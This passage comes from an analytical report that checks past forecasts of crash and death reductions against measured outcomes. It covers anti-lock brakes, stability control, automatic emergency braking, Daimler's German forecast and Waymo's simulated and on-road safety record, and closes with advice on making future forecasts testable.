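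Driver assistance will probably lower the number further. Naumann, Kreuger and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies*, modelled how warnings, automatic braking and lane keeping will spread through the American fleet. They replayed crashes from 2017 to 2019 for each future year and estimated how likely the cars involved were to have a working system switched on. They expect these systems to prevent 33 percent of the deaths that would happen in 2050 if the technology and its use stayed at 2017 to 2019 levels. The figure is 22 percent if people adopt and use the systems less than expected, and 38 percent if they adopt and use them more. The model leaves out fully automated vehicles.

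The next table shows how a 33 percent reduction would affect a forecast. The forecast starts from 40,000 deaths a year and assumes that automated vehicles drive 20 percent of the miles and that total travel does not increase.

| Automated vehicles compared with today's drivers | Lives saved if human drivers stay the same | Lives saved if human drivers have 33 percent fewer deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent safer | 7,200 | 4,560 |
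| 50 percent safer | 4,000 | 1,360 |

Improvement in human driving matters less when automated cars are better. It cuts the forecast number of lives saved by a little over a third if automation achieves a 90 percent reduction, and by two-thirds if it achieves 50 percent. A forecaster who expects only a modest benefit on rural highways should therefore worry most about the baseline there. The table somewhat understates the benefit of automation, because many of the crashes robotaxis still have happen when a human driver runs into them, and automatic braking in that driver's car would prevent some of those too.

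## Past forecasts checked against what happened

Most forecasts about automated vehicles are for future years. But forecasters made similar estimates for anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking, and researchers have since measured the effects of those systems. A few early forecasts about automated vehicles were also for years that have now passed.

### What a fair backtest needs

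A backtest compares a forecast with what later happened, so the forecast needs a date. Fagnant and Kockelman's estimate of 21,700 lives saved a year has no date, so no particular year's deaths can prove it wrong. The forecast and the later data must also cover the same outcome and population. A forecast of 30 percent fewer crashes could be right even if deaths fell by only 10 percent, or if crashes fell by only 10 percent in another country.

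The hardest part is separating the technology from everything else that changed. Evans, in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, studied seven General Motors models that gained anti-lock brakes as standard equipment in 1992. In Texas, the 1992 cars had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry roads. The 1991 versions, without the brakes, had 1,219 and 4,865. Comparing the ratios gives

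(579 ÷ 3,118) ÷ (1,219 ÷ 4,865) = 0.74

If the brakes make no difference on dry roads, they seem to cut wet-road crashes by 26 percent, a ratio of 0.74. But the same comparison for other models gives 0.90, so their 1992 cars also had relatively fewer wet-road crashes. Evans explains that crash patterns change as cars age, and that many 1992 cars were sold during the year and missed the winter. Dividing 0.74 by 0.90 gives 0.82, a reduction of 18 percent, so nearly a third of the apparent benefit came from something other than the brakes. With four more states included, the estimated reduction fell to 10 percent.

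### Anti-lock brakes

When a wheel is about to lock, anti-lock brakes release and reapply its brake many times a second, so the driver can brake hard and still steer. Evans reports that in 1986 a researcher analysed past crashes and predicted that fitting these brakes to every car in Germany could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent.

Test-track results were even more encouraging. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes tests that NHTSA ran in Ohio between 1988 and 1991. No vehicle swung out of line in 494 hard stops with four-wheel anti-lock brakes switched on. With the anti-lock system switched off, vehicles swung out of line in 72 of 88 stops on one very slippery surface. Anti-lock brakes shortened stopping distances by 14 percent on wet asphalt and concrete but lengthened them by 28 percent on gravel. In 1991 Congress told NHTSA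 to consider new brake standards for light vehicles, including anti-lock brakes.

In Munich, researchers randomly gave taxi drivers cars with or without antilock brakes, the best way to rule out other causes. Disappointingly, the two groups crashed equally often, but they had different types of crashes. Evans notes that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented.

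In the United States, NHTSA used fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993 to compare cars from the last two model years without antilock brakes with cars from the first two that had them. The control was multi-vehicle crashes on dry roads, which the brakes seemed to affect little. These fell from 1,021 to 858 because fewer of the newer cars were on the road. If the brakes had made no difference, fatal crashes in which a car rolled over or hit a fixed object should have fallen in proportion, from 431 to about 362, but they rose to 463. Fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads fell to 158, compared with about 207 expected from the control.

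In *Fatal crashes of passenger vehicles before and after adding antilock braking systems*, Farmer, Lund and colleagues studied models with no other significant design changes. They found that cars with antilock brakes were more often in crashes that killed their own occupants. In 1996 NHTSA indefinitely postponed any requirement for antilock brakes on light vehicles.

Kahane and Dang later repeated the analysis with data from 1995 to 2007. The crash definitions differ slightly between the two periods, but the pattern is the same.

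| Fatal crashes of cars with anti-lock brakes | 1989–1993 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Running off the road | 28 percent more | 9 percent more |
| Hitting pedestrians, cyclists or animals | 27 percent fewer | 13 percent fewer |
| With other vehicles on wet roads | 24 percent fewer | 12 percent fewer |
| All fatal crashes | Close to no change | 1 percent fewer, too small to distinguish from zero |

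The brakes reduced crashes of all severities by 6 percent for cars and 8 percent for pickups, SUVs and vans. The German forecast concerned severe crashes in another country, so the comparison is imperfect, but the American results are below its range on both measures.

The forecast failed because the brakes prevented some crashes but unexpectedly added others. The test drivers were experts who knew to press the pedal hard and steer gently. Safety officials suspected that ordinary drivers lifted their foot when the pedal vibrated, or pumped the brakes as they had in older cars. The increase in run-off-road crashes shrank after a publicity campaign began in 1995, which fits this explanation. But these crashes were still up 34 percent on wet, snowy and icy roads, and Kahane and Dang wrote that they were "still unable to provide a convincing explanation".

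Evans suspected that people drove a little faster because they trusted antilock brakes. Of a few hundred people he asked, none were confident that they ever drove slower because of the brakes, and many said they sometimes drove faster. Owners of the 1992 models in Oregon also had 18 percent more speeding convictions, relative to other offences, than owners of the 1991 models, but Evans warned that the cars' ages might explain this. NHTSA measured speeds on real roads and found no significant difference, although drivers with antilock brakes were slightly faster at each site. Faster driving is therefore a plausible but unproven explanation.

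### Electronic stability control

Stability control does not require drivers to learn a new way to brake. In the mid-2000s, American forecasters estimated how many lives it would save each year if every light vehicle had it. CBS News' *More-Stable Cars Would Save Lives* gives an early IIHS estimate of up to 7,000. CNNMoney's *Study* (2006) reports a later one of 10,000, about a third of the roughly 34,000 annual deaths. NHTSA estimated 5,300 to 10,300 when it proposed requiring the system. None of these estimates included a target year, so researchers cannot test them against national death totals and can only test the effect per vehicle.

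The IIHS estimate of 10,000 came from comparing vehicles that were identical except for stability control. Vehicles with it were 43 percent less likely to be in a fatal crash. NHTSA's 2007 evaluation, which Kahane and Dang cite, found much smaller reductions of 14 percent for cars and 28 percent for pickups, SUVs and vans. Those percentages of 34,000 deaths come to very roughly 4,800 to 9,500 lives saved, depending on the mix of vehicles. The forecast of 10,000 was probably too high, while the older estimate of 7,000 is near the middle of that range. NHTSA's forecast range includes most of this later range.

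By 2014 NHTSA had revised its effectiveness estimates again, lowering the figure for cars from 55 to 37.8 percent and raising the figure for light trucks and vans from 50 to 55.9 percent. These percentages must apply to a narrower group of crashes than the 14 and 28 percent figures do, probably those in which the driver loses control.

The assumption that stability control would prevent many loss-of-control crashes held up well. NHTSA's 2007 evaluation found 36 percent fewer fatal run-off-road crashes for cars and 70 percent fewer for light trucks. That outweighs the harm from anti-lock brakes, which come with every stability control system. Kahane and Dang multiply the two effects for cars:

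(1 + 0.09) × (1 − 0.36) = 0.70

Together, the two systems reduce fatal run-off-road crashes of cars by 30 percent.

The early estimates for stability control wrongly assumed that the first vehicles with the system were a good guide to all the others. Only about 29 percent of new light vehicles had it in model year 2006, so the estimates relied on a minority of models. Forecasters who apply Waymo's record to every automated vehicle are making the same assumption with even fewer cars.

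### Automatic emergency braking

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, estimated in 2018 how many 2016 crashes several driver aids could have prevented or made less severe if every vehicle had had them. Washington Traffic Safety Commission's *Do Automated Vehicle Crash Avoidance Technologies Keep Us Safe?* (2019) summarizes that work and the reductions that the insurance industry's Highway Loss Data Institute measured from claims. The AAA figures are essentially counts of target crashes, so multiplying them by the measured reductions gives a rough estimate of how many crashes the aids would prevent.

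| Driver aid | Crashes it could have helped with in 2016 | Measured reduction | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warning with emergency braking | 1,994,000 | 50 percent | 997,000 |
| Lane departure warning | 519,000 | 11 percent | 57,000 |
| Blind spot warning | 318,000 | 14 percent | 45,000 |

The three rows add up to about 1.1 million crashes prevented, or 40 percent of the 2,748,000 that AAA thought the aids could affect. The comparison is only approximate. AAA's first row includes pedestrians and cyclists, while the 50 percent applies to rear-end crashes. Its second row includes systems that steer the car as well as warnings. AAA's target numbers also add up to 83,000 more than its total because some crashes are targets for more than one system.

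Emergency braking has come closer to its expected benefit than lane departure warning, probably because it acts when the driver does not. Collision warning without automatic braking prevented only 27 percent of front-to-rear crashes. A more recent IIHS study of over 160,000 crashes found that emergency braking reduced rear-end collisions with other passenger vehicles by 53 percent, almost the same benefit as in the insurance data. But Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the reduction was only 38 percent for collisions with medium or heavy trucks and 41 percent for those with motorcycles.

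The benefit of emergency braking also varies with the situation. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission describes a study of rear-end crashes in 23 states that looked for unusual features, such as a turning car, an icy road or an unusual type of vehicle in front. These were present in 25.3 percent of crashes in which the striking car had emergency braking and 15.9 percent of those in which it did not. If the system halves rear-end crashes overall, then out of every 100 crashes that would happen without it, the roughly 16 with an unusual feature fall to 13 and the 84 ordinary ones fall to 37. Under that assumption, the system prevents 56 percent of ordinary crashes but only 20 percent of unusual ones.

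These results suggest that a system that works half the time overall may work much less often in situations that a simulation leaves out. They do not test the simulations of emergency braking for cyclists and pedestrians described earlier, because the 50 percent reduction is for rear-end collisions.

### Daimler's 10 percent by 2020

Daimler's researchers forecast that automation would reduce injury crashes caused mainly by cars in Germany by 10 percent, from 198,175 in 2010 to about 178,400 in 2020. *Verkehrsunfälle* (2021), from Germany's federal statistics office (Destatis), counts the same type of crash for later years, so its outcome measure and population match those of the forecast exactly. The distances in the table cover all motor vehicles.

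| Year | Injury crashes caused mainly by cars | Change from 2010 | Billion kilometres driven | Crashes per billion kilometres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 198,175 | | 704.8 | 281 |
| 2011 | 208,484 | 5.2 percent more | 717.6 | 291 |
| 2019 | 199,369 | 0.6 percent more | 755.0 | 264 |
| 2020 | 163,103 | 17.7 percent fewer | 673.0 (provisional) | 242 |

Crashes fell by more than forecast, but the whole fall happened in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. In every year from 2011 to 2019, the count was higher than in 2010. People drove 10.9 percent less in 2020 than in 2019. At the 2019 crash rate, this drop in driving alone would have reduced the number of crashes to about 177,700, enough to meet the forecast without any improvement in the cars.

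The crash rate also fell. This looks like a change in where and how people travelled, not a sudden improvement in cars. Deaths per billion kilometres stayed almost the same in 2020. Injury crashes fell by 24 percent on motorways, twice as much as in towns, and crashes caused mainly by cyclists rose by 15 percent.

Highly automated cars cannot have caused the 6 percent fall in the crash rate between 2010 and 2019. Winkle wrote in 2016 that no manufacturer had put one into series production. Even flawless cars would have needed to drive about a tenth of German car kilometres by 2020 to prevent 10 percent of the crashes, and they drove far less than that. Driver aids may have contributed to the fall. If Daimler's researchers meant to include those aids, and if the aids caused the entire fall, the result would still be short of 10 percent.

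The choice of base year matters here too, because the 2010 count was unusually low compared with 212,826 in 2009 and 208,484 in 2011. Crashes rose slightly from 2010 to 2019 but fell by 4.4 percent from 2011 to 2019.

Daimler's assumption that crashes would stay level without automation held at least until the pandemic. Crashes had fallen by 26 percent between 2001 and 2010, and projecting the same decline again would have given about 147,000 for 2019, far below the actual number. Daimler's assumption about adoption was too early, as was Fagnant and Kockelman's view that automated cars might reach the mass market by 2022 or 2025.

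### The one-third figure

In 2020 IIHS estimated that automated vehicles might prevent only about a third of crashes if they drove too much like people. Teoh and colleagues at the same institute have since measured a 68 percent reduction for Waymo. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the earlier estimate was wrong.

The one-third figure is a share of the fairly serious crashes in a national survey and assumes that every vehicle is automated. The 68 percent figure is a difference in crash rates on city streets where nearly all other vehicles still had human drivers, and it also includes milder crashes.

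Mixed traffic widens the gap between the two results. The survey's crashes involved about 1.8 drivers each. If each preventable crash results from one driver's error, an automated car that replaces a random driver would prevent only about 18 percent of that driver's crashes (33 ÷ 1.8), plus any it avoided by reacting better to others. Waymo's 68 percent is nearly four times as large.

The change in crash definitions probably does not explain a difference this large. Waymo's cars must be avoiding many crashes that involve speeding, bad decisions or other drivers' mistakes, which the IIHS scenario did not count as prevented. The institute had said that automated vehicles would need to put safety ahead of speed and convenience to prevent the other two-thirds. Waymo's cars on these streets do not meet the condition "if they drive like people." Other companies' cars may still meet it, and so may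 Waymo's on roads where it has no published comparison.

Teoh and colleagues' result is close to the industry coalition's estimate of 72 percent but does not confirm it either, because that estimate also assumed that every vehicle was automated.

### Waymo's simulation and its road record

Waymo's replay of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, is the closest thing to a simulated forecast for a complete automated driving system that now has a long road record. The software avoided 92 percent of the simulated crashes (about 85 to 96 percent, allowing for sampling error), close to the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes that Waymo reports on the road.

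The agreement is encouraging but only a loose test. The simulated crashes were all fatal, and the fleet has had too few deaths for a comparison. The fleet also drives outside the Phoenix area, and Waymo has changed its software many times since the replay. In the Phoenix area alone, the reduction in serious crashes is about 89 percent, with a wide margin of error because the estimate is based on a single crash.

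The simulated figure of 92 percent would have been a poor forecast for less severe crashes. If Waymo's cars had avoided 92 percent of all injury crashes, they would have had about 79 injury crashes by June 2026 instead of about 183.

The replay was more useful for showing which types of crash would remain. In every simulated crash that the software could not change, another vehicle hit the automated one from behind. On the road, front-to-rear crashes also show the smallest reduction in injuries.

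The road record also includes the crashes that automation adds, which the replay left out. If Waymo's cars caused many serious crashes of their own, the reduction on the road would be well below the simulated one. It is not, so such crashes have probably been rare so far. This evidence is weak because the fleet has had only three serious crashes.

### Making the next forecasts testable

A forecaster should publish a date and a range for each assumption, not just the final number. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone predicts automated vehicles will drive 5 percent of all miles in 2032 (range 2 to 10) and crash 70 percent less often per mile than the human drivers they replace (range 50 to 85). If total travel does not grow, crashes fall by 3.5 percent, or by 1 to 8.5 percent across the ranges.

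Researchers could not test that prediction with national totals, because the German count fell by 7 percent in 2010 and rose by 5 percent in 2011 without any automated cars. But they could test the adoption and safety assumptions separately. If the vehicles drove only 1 percent of the miles in 2032 but crashed 80 percent less often, the safety assumption would have held and the adoption assumption would have failed. If total crashes had also fallen by 3.5 percent for other reasons, someone who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that both assumptions were right.

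Ranges also need a stated probability. If a forecaster publishes ten ranges, each given a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, about one should miss. If five miss, the forecaster was overconfident. NHTSA's wide range for stability control was more useful than a single figure of 10,000 that turned out to be too high.

The definition of the outcome also has to stay the same. Germany began counting certain electric bicycles with ordinary ones in 2014, so a forecast about cyclists that started in 2010 would compare two different groups. In the United States, NHTSA changed its reporting rules for minor crashes in 2025. Teoh and colleagues read the account of every crash, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. A forecast about crashes with a deployed airbag or a reported injury would be easier to check, if companies publish their miles and police keep recording the same details.

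Forecasters should also choose the comparison group before the results come in, as Waymo did by publishing its human benchmarks early. For a new driver aid, this could be the same model without the aid, with a correction for the cars' ages like Evans's. For an automated fleet, it could be human drivers on the same streets, with a rule for weighting each area by the miles the fleet drives there.

Daimler next forecast a 19 percent reduction by 2030, to about 160,500 injury crashes caused mainly by cars. The pandemic already brought the count close to that number in 2020. To make the forecast testable, Daimler's researchers could replace the low 2010 base with an average of several years, adjust for the distance driven, and state what share of German kilometres they expect automated cars to drive in 2030. If the count reached 160,500 while automated cars drove only 1 percent of the kilometres,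 they could account for only a small part of the reduction, even if they caused no crashes.
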